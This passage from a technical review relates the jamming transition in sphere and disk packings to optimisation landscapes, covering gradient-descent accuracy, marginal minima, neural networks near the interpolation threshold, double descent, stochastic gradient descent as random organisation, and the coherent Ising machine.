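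Because plain gradient descent is slow near jamming, most simulations use faster optimisers. FIRE adds inertia to the motion. L-BFGS estimates the curvature from recent gradients and takes longer steps along soft directions. Both reach a minimum quickly, but not necessarily the one that gradient descent would reach. Suryadevara and colleagues therefore solved the gradient descent equation with CVODE, a solver that adapts its steps and stays stable when stiff and soft modes occur together. They tightened its error tolerance until the minima stopped changing.

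The comparison covered systems of 8 to 4,096 disks at φ = 0.9, with each method started from the same random points. The share of starts from which FIRE and L-BFGS reached the right minimum fell exponentially with the number of disks and was practically zero above about 64 disks. Neither optimiser reached the right minimum from any of 640,000 starting points on a plane through the energy landscape of 128 disks. Plain gradient descent with a commonly used step-size rule did better, but it also failed in larger systems. With steps chosen to make it 98% accurate, it took much longer than CVODE.

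The optimisers also made the basins look fractal. To measure how jagged a border is, one can cover it with boxes of side s and count them. The number grows as s^(−D), with D = 1 for a smooth curve. Here φ_J is about 0.84:

| Packing fraction | CVODE | FIRE | L-BFGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.17 | 1.24 | 1.34 |
| 0.86 | 1.10 | 1.33 | 1.40 |

The basin borders computed with optimisers become more jagged as the system approaches jamming, but the accurately computed borders do not. Suryadevara and colleagues also found that the lengths of random lines inside basins follow a log-normal distribution, so basins, unlike fractals, have a typical size.

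Basins have a compact core and long, thin "tentacles", and in high dimensions the largest sphere that fits inside a basin holds a negligible share of the basin's volume. A random start therefore almost always lies in a tentacle, close to a border, as Kurchan and Laloux assumed. The FIRE minimiser starts to make errors just outside that sphere, probably because its inertia carries it over nearby ridges into other basins.

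The errors matter much less for averages over many packings. FIRE and L-BFGS find the same set of minima as CVODE but reach some of them more often, mainly those with large basins and low energies. Their relative error in the average energy is small, but it shrinks only as N^(−1/6), so reducing it tenfold takes a million times as many particles. They also slightly shift the estimate of φ_J in finite systems. Charbonneau and Morse similarly found that the step-size settings of gradient descent changed where individual runs ended but not the averages. The index curves of Bautista and Corwin, which average over 100 descents, should therefore be fairly reliable.

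Bautista and Corwin, among others, had concluded that the minimum found from a given start depends unavoidably on the numerical method. Suryadevara and colleagues disagree, and for systems of up to about a thousand particles their evidence is stronger, since all the solvers they tested converged to the same path as they reduced the error. The question is harder to settle in larger systems because the computing time of CVODE grows as N^(5/2), so ten times as many particles take about 300 times as long. Suryadevara and colleagues also mention that other physicists have found fractal large basins for a single particle among random obstacles, an exception that remains unexplained.

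### Which marginal minima descent reaches

In the p-spin model the energy alone determines how many downhill directions a typical stationary point has, so nearly all marginal minima lie at the threshold energy e_th. Pacco (2025), in *Exploring high-dimensional random landscapes*, explains that this is special to models where every interaction involves the same number of spins. A mixed model, such as one with both three-spin and four-spin interactions, has marginal minima over a range of energies. Descent still ends at a marginal minimum, but the energy of that minimum depends on the temperature at which the starting point was in equilibrium, and can be below e_th. Nobody yet knows how to calculate the final energy from the starting temperature.

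Packings resemble the mixed model in this respect, since they are marginally stable whichever φ_J their preparation gives them. Charbonneau and Morse found a further similarity in the Mari–Kurchan model, where the final state starts to depend on the initial one at a different point from where the equilibrium dynamics freezes. In the pure p-spin model, the two points coincide.

Marginal minima therefore limit where descent can end but do not determine the exact endpoint. Kent-Dobias (2024), in *Algorithm-independent bounds on complex optimization through the statistics of marginal optima*, used this to develop a method for predicting the range of energies that algorithms can reach. If algorithms stop only at marginal minima, those energies must lie where such minima exist.

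Marginal minima are difficult to count because at most energies they are a tiny minority of the stationary points. The companion paper, *Conditioning the complexity of random landscapes on marginal optima* (2024), introduces a method that counts only stationary points whose lowest curvature is zero. This condition is not sufficient, because a single zero curvature can lie well below all the others, as at the transition of the convex perceptron. The method therefore also fixes the sum of all the curvatures and lowers it until the continuous part of their distribution reaches zero.

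Kent-Dobias tested the prediction on the problem of maximising a sum of squared random functions of N variables, with N from 16 to 2,048. He compared gradient descent with approximate message passing, an algorithm that starts at the centre of the sphere of allowed points and moves out to the surface in N perpendicular steps. As N grew, the lowest curvature at the points where both algorithms ended approached zero. Their final energies, extrapolated to large N, lay inside the predicted range for every version of the problem, though the range was often wide. Gradient descent often stopped above the threshold energy, while message passing usually got below it. A gap remained between the lowest marginal minima and the true optimum, and Kent-Dobias expects no generic algorithm to cross it.

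Descent has been observed to prefer marginal minima, but this has not been proved. Two possible reasons are that flat directions make the basins of these minima larger, and that the minima cluster along those directions into wide, flat regions. Pacco describes a result that counts against clustering as the general explanation. In mixed models, only the marginal minima at the threshold lie close together with low barriers between them. Descent also reaches marginal minima above and below the threshold, which are far apart and separated by high barriers.

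Counts of minima predict where gradient descent gets stuck more precisely in phase retrieval, the problem of recovering an unknown vector from the sizes of its projections onto random directions. Maillard, Bonnaire and Biroli (2026), in *Topological Exploration of High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Landscapes*, calculated how many minima the loss has at each energy and ran gradient descent with 512 variables. The runs that got stuck had average energies close to the value at which the theory predicts the most minima, and the distribution of curvatures there matched the calculated one, including its tails. In this problem descent seems to end at the most common kind of minimum, whereas in mixed spin models the starting point also matters.

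## Neural networks with barely enough parameters to fit their data

Theory can locate the jamming transition of the perceptron, which has a single layer of weights. For networks with several layers, the evidence comes mainly from experiments that Geiger and colleagues ran in 2018 and 2019. They gave networks more and more examples to memorise until training failed, and found a transition that resembles the jamming of ellipses. Training was also unfinished near the transition, but they did not establish which directions of the landscape caused this.

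### A network as a packing

A fully connected network passes its input through several layers of units. Each unit adds up the outputs of the previous layer with adjustable weights, adds an adjustable constant, and applies a fixed function such as the rectified linear one (ReLU). The networks in these experiments have one output f, whose sign is the predicted label. For an example with label y = ±1, define

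Δ = ½ − yf.

The network fits the example if Δ is negative, which means that it gives the right label with a margin of at least ½. The training loss, called the quadratic hinge loss, is

L = (1/P) Σ ½Δ²,

where P is the number of training examples and the sum runs over the unfitted ones. Apart from the factor 1/P, this is the energy of a packing of soft spheres.

| Packing | Network |
|---|---|
| N particle coordinates | N weights and constants |
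| Pair of particles | Training example |
| Contact | Unfitted example |
| Overlap of a touching pair | Δ, the amount by which an example misses the margin |
| Packing fraction φ | Examples per parameter, P/N |

An unfitted example can still have the right label if yf lies between 0 and ½. Each example involves nearly all the parameters, so a network should not have separate regions that relax independently, as large packings do.

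The hinge loss is less common than cross-entropy but works about as well. Geiger and colleagues retrained a strong image classifier of the time with the hinge loss and got error rates of 3.61%, 3.65% and 3.82% in three runs, against 3.72% with cross-entropy.

### The jump at 2.8 examples per parameter

The main experiment used random inputs with random labels, which a network can only memorise. The networks had about 8,000 parameters and two, three or five hidden layers. Each run took 10 million steps with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each parameter separately, and every step used all the examples.

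The loss reached zero below 2.8 examples per parameter. Above 2.9, training settled at a positive loss with about 0.75 unfitted examples per parameter. A network of 8,000 parameters could fit 22,400 examples, but when given slightly more than 23,200 it left about 6,000 unfitted, roughly a quarter of them. Few of these were misclassified just above the threshold, because the number of misclassified examples rose smoothly from zero as the loss increased.

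For P/N between 2.8 and 2.9, the number of unfitted examples was still changing after 10 million steps, and the results were scattered. The scatter disappeared when Geiger and colleagues plotted the number of unfitted examples against the loss instead of P/N. Packings behave the same way, because the energy measures a packing's distance from its own threshold and φ does not.

In a separate set of runs, they narrowed the layers until training failed, to find the smallest number of parameters N* with which a network could fit P random examples. N* was nearly the same at every depth they tried. It was proportional to P only after long training, and with short training the networks could not fit the larger data sets at all. N* also depended slightly on the optimiser and the number of examples per step, much as φ_J depends on how the packing is prepared.

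Geiger and colleagues found the same kind of jump with real data. They reduced pictures of handwritten digits to ten numbers each and trained networks of 3,900 parameters to tell odd digits from even ones. The number of unfitted examples jumped to about 0.5 per parameter. The networks needed far fewer parameters to fit these labels than to fit random ones, and N* seemed to grow more slowly than P, presumably because pictures of the same digit are alike, so fitting one helps to fit the others.

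### How many parameters guarantee a fit

Descent can fail in two ways, because there is no solution or because it gets stuck in a local minimum. Contact counting rules out the second for large enough networks. As for ellipses, a minimum with positive loss needs at least as many unfitted examples as the pre-stress part of the Hessian has negative eigenvalues. If these make up a share C₀ of all the eigenvalues, the minimum needs at least C₀N unfitted examples. There are only P examples in total, so for C₀N > P no such minimum can exist. The transition must therefore lie at

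N* ≤ P/C₀.

*A jamming transition from under- to over-parametrization affects generalization in deep learning* (Spigler, Geiger and colleagues, 2019) gives a non-rigorous argument that C₀ = ½ in ReLU networks with random labels. Reversing the sign of the last layer's weights reverses the output, and random labels favour neither sign, so positive and negative eigenvalues of the pre-stress part are equally common. The measured spectra were symmetric for both the digits and random data. For networks with the smooth tanh function, C₀ was about 0.43, so 2.3 parameters per example are enough.

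The bound needs a correction for ReLU networks, because their output has a kink wherever a unit switches on or off. A minimum can lie at the bottom of a V-shaped kink even if the curvature on both sides is negative. Between 21% and 25% of directions had such kinks at the transition. Accounting for these kinks lowers the minimum number of unfitted examples from N/2 to about N/4, and the bound becomes N* ≤ 4P.

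The bound guarantees a fit to only 2,000 examples for a network of 8,000 parameters, which fitted eleven times as many in the experiment. It is still useful because it depends on neither depth nor a detailed theory of training. It assumes that C₀ stays well above zero in large networks, which Spigler and colleagues conjecture from measurements made after training. It also assumes that the output remains sensitive to all the parameters. A badly initialised network can give the same output for every input, in which case extra parameters don't help. Even when the bound applies, it limits only where descent can stop, not how long descent takes to get there.

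### Flat directions, a gap and a band

With 0.75 unfitted examples per parameter, the stiffness part of the Hessian has zero curvature along a quarter of all directions, or about 2,000 in a network of 8,000 parameters. Geiger and colleagues computed the spectrum just above the transition and found a spike at zero from these flat directions, then a gap, then a continuous band, as in packings of ellipses.

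The gap affects the speed of descent. If the examples added curvature in random directions, the band would follow the Marchenko–Pastur law with c = 0.75 and run from 0.018 to 3.5. The stiffest mode would be about 190 times as stiff as the softest, and plain gradient descent would need roughly 440 steps to shrink the slowest displacement by a factor of 100. Real networks have a wider range of curvatures. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026), a review of the field, describes spectra of trained networks with a few very large eigenvalues and a heavier tail than this law predicts. Still, the estimate suggests that the band does not explain why some runs are unfinished after 10 million steps.

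The remaining quarter of the directions is strictly flat only where the loss is zero. Above the transition, the pre-stress part spreads the spike into a range of small positive and negative curvatures. Geiger and colleagues found that the size of these curvatures is proportional to √L. ReLU networks ended training with about 10% of their eigenvalues negative, either because kinks stopped descent along those directions or because training had not finished.

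ReLU networks also have flat directions unrelated to jamming. Multiplying a hidden unit's bias and incoming weights by any positive factor, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same factor, leaves the output unchanged, so there is one strictly flat direction per hidden unit.

### Power laws without a theory

Near the transition, the density of small overlaps among unfitted examples scaled as Δ^θ, and the density of small gaps among fitted ones scaled as |Δ|^(−γ). The small overlaps correspond to weak forces in a packing, and the small gaps to near-contacts.

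| System | θ | γ |
|---|---|---|
| Sphere packings, mean-field theory | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| ReLU networks, random data | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Tanh networks, random data | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| ReLU networks, handwritten digits | not determined | 0.25 |

Geiger and colleagues take the power laws as a sign of marginal stability, and suggest that networks learn in avalanches, with many examples becoming fitted or unfitted at once. The exponents alone do not show that networks are marginally stable. For θ = 0.3, the stability condition for spheres, γ ≥ 1/(2+θ), requires γ to be at least 0.43, and the measured value is less than half that. Networks need not satisfy this condition, because its derivation assumes that every sideways displacement reduces an overlap. But without a corresponding condition for networks, we cannot tell how close they are to instability.

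Another set of networks, studied at the same time, does have the same exponents as jammed spheres. Franz, Hwang and Urbani (2018), in *Jamming in multilayer supervised learning models*, trained networks with a few hidden units, each connected to a separate block of inputs. They trained only the weights into the hidden units. A fixed rule combined the hidden units into one output by multiplying them (the parity machine), adding them after applying a smooth function (the committee machine) or averaging them after a ReLU. The researchers started with a margin too large to satisfy and lowered it until the loss reached zero.

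The parity and ReLU machines were isostatic at every load (number of examples per weight) tested. The committee machine was isostatic only above a load of about 1.75, and had fewer contacts than weights below that. In every isostatic case, the exponents θ and γ were about 0.42 and 0.41, and the number of extra contacts grew as the square root of the pressure.

The agreement is surprising because each condition depends on several hidden units, instead of the single number that matters in a perceptron. The outputs of the hidden units form a point in a space of a few dimensions, and the condition allows only part of that space. Franz, Hwang and Urbani explain the agreement by calculating that, close to jamming, only the point's distance to the boundary of the allowed part behaves singularly. The equations therefore reduce to those of the perceptron.

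The fully trainable networks of Geiger and colleagues do not fit this scheme. In the theory, power laws need both isostatic contacts and a hierarchy of basins, but these networks show power laws with only 0.75 contacts per parameter. They may belong to a new class. Their exponents come from only about two decades of data, so they may also change closer to the transition. In the committee and ReLU machines, one power law held for gaps between 0.001 and 1, and the final one appeared only at smaller gaps.

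### What slows training near the transition

Geiger and colleagues wrote that the unfinished runs between 2.8 and 2.9 examples per parameter were "presumably" due to the usual slowing near a critical point. Geiger, Petrini and Wyart (2020) later gave the same explanation in *A Phase Diagram for Deep Learning*. They trained networks with two hidden layers on 5,000 images and found that the boundary of the zero-loss region moved when they allowed more training time. This is better evidence than the first experiment because they followed the gradient closely instead of using Adam, but neither study traced the delay to a particular mode.

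An isolated mode is the natural candidate for what slows optimisation on the fitted side of the transition. The many strictly flat directions cannot be the cause. The force-balance argument for an isolated mode does not depend on the details of the model, and such a mode slows down the convex perceptron, which, like these networks, has fewer contacts than variables.

Hwang and Ikeda measured that mode in a perceptron, but nobody appears to have published such a measurement for a deep network. It would not be difficult, because the force-balance formula gives the mode's curvature as |∇L|²/(2L), and most training programs already compute the loss and the gradient. One could train networks with the hinge loss at several values of P/N just below the threshold, and check whether this ratio settles at a value that falls to zero as P/N approaches the threshold. Computing the Hessian at the end of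 each run would show whether a single eigenvalue lies between the flat directions and the band.

The slowdown probably has a different cause when the network cannot fit its data. The formerly flat quarter of the directions then has curvatures of order √L, so the directions with positive curvature become soft modes as the final loss L approaches zero. Many modes would therefore slow descent near the transition from zero to positive loss, as in the convex perceptron above its critical load.

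The negative curvatures may matter as well. In one tanh network with 2,232 parameters and 11,000 examples, Geiger and colleagues counted 11 negative eigenvalues after 10 million steps, the lowest at −5 × 10⁻⁵. After 100 million steps there were six, the lowest at −4 × 10⁻⁶. Training ten times longer reduced the size of the most negative curvature about twelvefold, which is similar to the 1/t decay of the lowest curvature in Kurchan and Laloux's simplest spin glass. Two snapshots of a single network trained with Adam are weak evidence, but they are the only direct data on slow directions in these experiments, and they suggest saddles rather than an isolated mode.

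The optimiser could also cause part of the delay. In their runs of 2 million steps with the hinge loss, Geiger and colleagues started with a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and divided it by ten every 250,000 steps, so the final rate was ten million times smaller than the first. If the longer runs followed a similar schedule, some may have been unfinished because their steps had become tiny.

### Why cross-entropy blurs the transition

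Most classifiers minimise the cross-entropy loss, which for one example is

log(1 + exp(−yf)).

The hinge loss of a fitted example is exactly zero, but cross-entropy is positive for every example. An example with yf = 5 still adds 0.0067 to the loss and contributes to the gradient. In the packing analogy, this corresponds to particles that repel each other at every distance, so there is no sharp difference between touching and not touching.

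Below the threshold, training with the hinge loss stops once the network has fitted every example, whereas training with cross-entropy never stops, because the total loss can approach zero only if the weights grow without limit. Suppose for simplicity that the output is linear in the weights and that there is one example. Once yf, the product of label and output, is large, it grows at a rate proportional to exp(−yf), so yf grows as log t and the loss falls as 1/t. Packings near φ_J also lose energy as 1/t before the exponential stage, but in the network the power law comes from the shape of the loss and would appear even far from any transition.

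In practice, people stop training after a fixed time, and the result depends on that time. Geiger and colleagues still found a transition with cross-entropy, at almost the same place as with the hinge loss, by counting classification errors instead of waiting for the loss to vanish. But they could not study the critical behaviour close to the transition. Slow training with cross-entropy is therefore poor evidence for critical slowing unless the comparison includes networks well away from the threshold.

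### The peak in test error

The threshold also affects how well a network performs on new data. Spigler and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers on up to 50,000 pictures of digits. As they added parameters, the test error fell, rose to a sharp peak at N*, and then fell slowly. Machine-learning researchers call this pattern double descent and call N* the interpolation threshold.

The peak in test error disappeared when Spigler and colleagues used each run's lowest test error instead of its final one. Most of the excess error near N* therefore arises late in training. Larger networks generalised better and finished training sooner, because they reached zero loss on the training set.

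A linear model explains why the slow stage and the damage occur together. *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation–Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization* (Li and Goldenfeld, 2026) solves the training dynamics of linear regression, where d weights are fitted to P labels that contain noise of variance D. Let a = d/P be the number of weights per example.

1. To fit the noise, the weights move along each mode by a squared distance of about D/λ, where λ is the curvature. The softest modes move farthest.

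2. The motion along a mode takes a time of order 1/λ, so the softest modes also move last.

3. Near the threshold at a = 1, the curvatures extend down to about (1 − a)²/4, which is the edge of the Marchenko–Pastur law. The training time is therefore of order 4/(1 − a)².

4. Averaging D/λ over the modes gives a final test error of D/(1 − a) for a < 1.

With a = 0.9, the test error is ten times the noise and the training time is about 400. With a = 0.99, the error is a hundred times the noise and the time is about 40,000. At the threshold, the test error keeps growing as √t. Stopping early helps because the softest modes, which would add the most test error, have not yet moved. Simulations with 10,000 examples agreed with the theory on both sides of the threshold.

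This is a proven case in which soft modes make training slow near the interpolation threshold. As in Harukuni Ikeda's model of random linear equations, the slowdown comes from the edge of the plateau rather than an isolated mode. Training time grows as the inverse square of the distance to the threshold, while in sphere packings the exponent is above 3. Beyond the threshold, where the ratio a of parameters to data points exceeds 1, a fraction (a − 1)/a of the directions is flat. These directions don't delay the fit, but the weights keep their starting values along them however long training lasts.

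Deep networks need another argument for the peak, since their outputs are not linear in the weights. Geiger, Petrini and Wyart fix the overall size of the output and ask how many parameters the network needs to fit every example with a margin ε. If, for small ε, this number exceeds N* by an amount proportional to ε, a network with N parameters can reach a margin proportional to N − N*. The hinge loss requires a fixed margin, so the network must scale up its output by a factor proportional to 1/(N − N*). Outputs this large vary strongly from one input to the next, which increases the test error. Measured outputs grow roughly this way. Averaging the outputs of 20 networks trained from different starting points removed the peak, so most of the excess error comes from random differences between runs.

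Training may also be slow near N* because the weights have to move farther to produce a larger output. No one has separated this effect from that of soft modes.

The threshold depends on the training procedure as well as the network. To account for both, Lafon and Thomas (2021), in *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning*, describe a procedure's effective complexity, the largest number of examples on which it reaches almost zero training error. Longer training, a larger network or less regularisation raises it. A network can therefore pass through the threshold during training, and its test error can rise and then fall again. Huang and Deng conclude that a complete theory of double descent in deep networks is still missing.

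### Spare units in two-layer networks

Whether a network has parameters to spare can also be judged without counting examples. *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli, 2026) studies a network that learns to imitate another one, called the teacher. It uses the exact average loss over all possible inputs, which corresponds to infinitely many examples. P/N is then infinite, so the bound on N* guarantees nothing, but zero loss is still possible because the learner can copy the teacher.

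When the learner had as many hidden units as the teacher, gradient descent usually got stuck. The final loss took one of a few discrete values, depending on how many of the learner's units pointed away from the teacher's. The remaining units compensated for the misaligned ones, which held the configuration in place. With a few extra units, descent got stuck much less often. The table gives results for a teacher with 17 hidden units, using 10,000 random starts in each case.

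| Hidden units in the learner | Runs that reached zero loss | Runs stuck with one reversed unit | Runs stuck with three reversed units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 13% | 28% | 19% |
| 18 | 59% | 0% | 11% |
| 19 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.3% |

One extra unit opened a downhill direction at every minimum with a single reversed unit, but minima with two or more reversed units survived. Another comparison in the same paper gave a less dramatic result for 19 units. Plain descent reached zero loss in 78% of runs, and in 99.5% when the output weights were also trainable. The landscape becomes easier to optimise in stages, rather than at one sharp threshold as in the jamming picture.

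Some runs were slow for a reason unrelated to soft modes. When Huang and colleagues fixed the length of each unit's weights and gave the learner two extra units, many runs failed to settle within 12 million steps. They lingered at combinations of different minima that are unstable according to the theory, and their gradients suggested that a saddle point was nearby.

### Models trained today

A network is close to the threshold only if the size of its training set nearly matches the number of examples it can memorise. In the experiments with random labels, training was unfinished in a window about 3.5% wide. A network whose size was chosen for other reasons is unlikely to be this close to the threshold.

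Image classifiers have usually been well below the threshold. Lafon and Thomas give the example of AlexNet, a 2012 network with 60 million parameters and 1.2 million training pictures. With a thousand possible categories, each label carries about ten bits, so memorising all the labels takes about 0.2 bits per parameter. In experiments by Geiger and colleagues, networks memorised about 2.8 bits per parameter when trained on random binary labels, which carry one bit each.

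Most large language models have too few parameters to memorise their training data. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) measured a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-type models trained on random data. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 bits for a family of small transformers, the type of network used in language models, so the figure depends on the architecture and training. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 10 billion parameters can store 36 billion bits. For a training text of 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), that is less than 0.004 bits per token, far too little to memorise the text. The 2025 study also found that double descent peaks when the data begin to exceed the model's capacity, and that most modern language models have far more data than that.

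Fine-tuning the same model on a few thousand short texts would put it far below the threshold instead. In both cases the model is so far from the transition that critical slowing should not matter. Common techniques also weaken this slowing in models that do come close. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, adds a constant curvature to every direction. In Li and Goldenfeld's model, a constant of 0.01 keeps the training time below about 100 even at the threshold, where it would otherwise diverge.

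Trained networks nonetheless have many soft directions. Huang and Deng report that most of the networks' Hessian eigenvalues are near zero, whatever the task. In networks with many more parameters than the data require, some of these eigenvalues correspond to strictly flat directions, because the solutions form a connected region of many dimensions. The rest are small curvatures that can slow descent, and nobody has yet explained their number by counting unfitted examples.

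## Random noise and annealing near jamming

Plain gradient descent follows the full gradient of a fixed energy. Most training algorithms follow a random part of the gradient instead, and some optimisers change the landscape while they descend. Small random kicks that act only on overlapping particles lead to almost the same jamming threshold as plain descent. When the landscape changes slowly, soft modes can help the optimiser reach lower energies.

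### Kicking only the particles that overlap

Random organisation began as a model of particles in a thick liquid under slow, repeated shear. Such a liquid flows reversibly, so each shear cycle returns a particle to its starting point unless it has collided with another. The simplified model gives every overlapping particle a small random kick at each step and leaves the others in place. At low density the kicks eventually separate all the particles, and the system stops permanently in what physicists call an absorbing state. At higher density some particles always overlap, so the motion never ends and the state is called active.

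In biased random organisation, each kick pushes two overlapping particles apart along the line joining their centres. When the kicks are small, this is close to gradient descent with noise. Large kicks stop the particles from settling at densities where small kicks would let them settle. *Emergent universal long-range structure in random-organizing systems* (Anand, Zhang and Martiniani, 2025) puts the boundary between absorbing and active states at a packing fraction of only 0.395 for disks with the largest kick equal to one particle diameter.

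Particles can also come to rest while they still touch. Ness and Cates (2020), in *Absorbing-state transitions in granular materials close to jamming*, added a rule that a disk stops if its centre lies inside the polygon formed by its touching neighbours. With kicks of 0.03 particle radii, the disks came to rest without contacts below a packing fraction of 0.812 and caged by their neighbours above 0.872. Between these values they wandered indefinitely. With kicks below 0.01 radii, the disks always came to rest, and the contact-free and caged states met at a packing fraction of about 0.84, the usual jamming threshold for disks. In an optimisation problem, the contact-free state corresponds to a solution and the caged state to a local minimum with some constraints still violated. Ness and Cates imposed the caging rule instead of deriving it from forces, and a stricter rule brought the wandering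 back even for small kicks.

### Stochastic gradient descent on spheres

A training loss is a sum over examples, and stochastic gradient descent uses a random subset of them, the batch, at each step. The energy of a packing is a sum over pairs of particles, so Zhang and Martiniani (2024), in *Absorbing state dynamics of stochastic gradient descent*, used random batches of overlapping pairs. Their spheres of radius R repel with energy ½(2R − r) when the distance r between their centres is less than 2R, so the repulsive force stays constant as the overlap shrinks.

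1. Each overlapping pair joins the batch with probability b. If it does, both spheres move apart by α/2, where α is the learning rate.

2. The average displacement is αb/2, the same as in ordinary gradient descent with learning rate αb.

3. The variance of the displacement is α²b(1 − b)/4. It is zero when b = 1, because the batch then contains every overlapping pair.

4. A biased random kick, drawn evenly from 0 to ε, has mean ε/2 and variance ε²/12. The means agree if α = ε/b, and the variances then agree if b = 3/4.

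With these settings, stochastic gradient descent and biased random organisation are nearly the same process. In both, the noise acts only on overlapping pairs, so it stops when no overlaps remain. Unlike thermal noise, it does not keep the particles moving from one solution to another, so flat directions still do not slow the process.

As the learning rate approached zero, the critical packing fraction approached 0.64 for every batch size. Plain descent from random starts jams at the same fraction, so batch noise did not produce denser sphere packings. A large learning rate lowers the critical fraction. For disks with α = 0.5 and b = 0.5, Anand and colleagues found 0.615 instead of about 0.84.

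Zhang and Martiniani also studied how the motion dies out near the critical density φ_c. Just above it, the share of overlapping particles in the steady state varied as (φ − φ_c)^0.84. On both sides, the time to settle varied as |φ − φ_c|^(−1.08). Moving ten times closer to φ_c reduces this share about sevenfold and lengthens the settling time about twelvefold. These exponents belong to the Manna class, a group of models in which activity spreads among a fixed number of particles. Data for b = 0.2 and b = 1 fell on common curves when rescaled with the Manna exponents, but Zhang and Martiniani assumed those exponents and fitted only φ_c, so a small change in the exponents would be hard to detect.

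The twelvefold increase is much smaller than in noiseless relaxation of harmonic spheres, where the same approach to jamming lengthens the final decay by a factor of hundreds or more. Part of the difference probably comes from the constant force. Harmonic spheres push more weakly as their overlap shrinks, which produces the long exponential tail. Here a pair that barely overlaps is pushed apart as hard as any other, so the last overlaps can disappear in a finite number of steps.

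### Flatter minima above the threshold

Above φ_c, stochastic gradient descent never comes to rest. Zhang and Martiniani moved every sphere in the steady state by a random amount, typically 3% of its radius, and measured the average rise in energy, which is smaller in flatter regions of the energy landscape. Smaller batches led to flatter regions, as they do in neural networks.

Noise alone does not explain this preference. In random coordinate descent, which moves a random subset of particles, each along the full force on it, smaller batches led to sharper regions. The difference arises because random coordinate descent always follows the complete energy, whereas stochastic gradient descent follows a different partial energy at each step. A configuration therefore persists under stochastic gradient descent only if it is nearly stable for many of these partial energies.

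Anand and colleagues found the same effect in simulations of about 318,000 disks. Higher learning rates also led to flatter regions, as did giving the two particles in a pair equal and opposite kicks instead of independent ones. Equal and opposite kicks also suppress density differences over long distances, and the researchers use a theory with no fitted parameters to calculate the flatness from these differences.

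Flatness in this sense differs from having many soft modes. For a smooth energy, the average rise in energy is proportional to the sum of all the curvatures, and the stiff directions dominate that sum. Under the constant force used here, the rise comes mainly from pairs of particles that are almost touching. The experiments therefore show where the noise takes the particles, but not whether soft modes slow them on the way.

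### Whether the ordinary exponents survive near jamming

Because biased random organisation produces jammed packings when the kicks become very small, Wilken and Chaikin (2022), in *Dynamical approach to the jamming problem*, proposed that random close packing itself belongs to the Manna class. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Anomalous Criticality of Absorbing Phase Transition toward Jamming*, tested this for two-, three- and four-dimensional packings. In two dimensions, with disks of two sizes, the result depended on the size of the kicks:

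| Kick size, in small-disk diameters | Motion in the active state | Transition to rest |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Particles move freely | Ordinary Manna exponents |
| 0.3 to 1 | Neighbours cage each particle for a long time | Exponents change with kick size |
| Below 0.3 | The contact network hardly changes | No sharp critical density |

The sharp transition disappears because the gaps between particles differ from place to place and no longer change. Where the gaps are small, particles keep colliding after the rest of the packing has stopped moving.

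1. Large crowded patches are rare. The chance of finding one with n particles falls as exp(−An).

2. Activity in a patch stops only if it dies out everywhere in the patch at once, so a patch stays active for a time that grows as exp(Bn).

3. At time t, only patches with more than (ln t)/B particles are still active. Their share is of order exp(−A(ln t)/B) = t^(−A/B).

The activity therefore decays as a power of time. The constants A and B depend on density, so a range of densities shows power laws with different exponents, whereas an ordinary transition has one critical density and one exponent. Physicists call this a Griffiths effect.

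Wang and colleagues support the explanation by comparing a map of which particles stayed active longest with a map of the contact forces, which they computed by treating the same configurations as soft spheres. The two maps had a correlation of 0.88 for kicks of 0.1 diameters and 0.93 for kicks of 0.01, so the particles that are hardest to bring to rest tend to carry the largest forces. In crystals, where the gaps are much more even, the Griffiths effect vanished and most of the ordinary exponents returned, but the settling-time exponent was about 1.08 instead of 1.23.

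Galliano and Berthier argue instead that the exponents change because a random start leaves the packing's structure slowly rearranging while the activity dies out, which distorts the measurement. They argue that the ordinary exponents return if the system first settles in the active state and then approaches the transition gradually. Wang and colleagues started their runs from random positions, so this objection applies to them. But slow preparation would not remove the uneven gaps, which every disordered packing near φ_J has. Running the smallest kicks from well-settled configurations would test the two explanations against each other. For now, the ordinary exponents are well supported for large kicks but doubtful close to jamming.

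Both groups reject the idea that the Manna class determines the structure of jammed packings. Wilken and colleagues had measured an exponent of 0.58 for small gaps, well above the mean-field value of 0.41. Galliano and Berthier found the mean-field value in their own packings, and they think Wilken's group measured too far from jamming. They reduced the kick size by about one ten-millionth of its value at each of 200 million steps, adjusting the density to keep the share of overlapping particles below 20%. Their final kicks were about ten million times smaller than the smallest in the earlier study, and their packings lacked only about 7 of their 10,000 contacts.

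Shrinking the kicks also confines each run to a smaller part of the landscape. Galliano and Berthier copied a configuration four times and ran the copies with different random kicks. Above a kick size of about 0.11, the copies explored the same region, but below it they stayed farther apart than any of them travelled, which fits a landscape of basins within basins.

### How soft modes help the coherent Ising machine

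The coherent Ising machine is an optical device for problems with yes-or-no variables. Each variable s_i is +1 or −1, and the task is to minimise the Ising energy

−½ Σ J_ij s_i s_j,

where the couplings J_ij define the problem. The standard test case has random couplings of variance 1/N between all pairs, and its lowest energy is about −0.7632 per variable. The machine replaces each s_i with a continuous variable x_i, a soft spin, and minimises

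E = Σ (x_i⁴/4 − a x_i²/2) − ½ Σ J_ij x_i x_j.

The operator slowly raises a, which depends on the gain of a laser, then reads off the sign of each x_i. *The geometry and dynamics of annealed optimization in the coherent Ising machine* (Ghimenti, Sriram and colleagues, 2025) explains how soft modes guide this process.

1. At low gain the only minimum is at x = 0, where the curvatures lie between −a − 2 and −a + 2. When a reaches −2, the softest curvature reaches zero and the spins begin to move away from the origin.

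2. At a minimum the gradient is zero. Differentiating this condition with respect to a gives

   H (dx/da) = x,

   where H is the Hessian. Along a mode of curvature λ, the displacement per unit of gain is the component of x along that mode divided by λ. Raising a by 0.01 changes this component by 1% if λ = 1, but by 100% if λ = 0.01.

3. A large displacement along a soft mode can carry spins near zero across it and change their signs. If λ reaches zero, the formula breaks down, the minimum disappears and the spins descend to a new one. Such changes can lower the Ising energy.

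4. For a range of gains, the curvatures at the lowest minima extend down to zero, as in marginally stable packings, so small increases in gain keep flipping spins.

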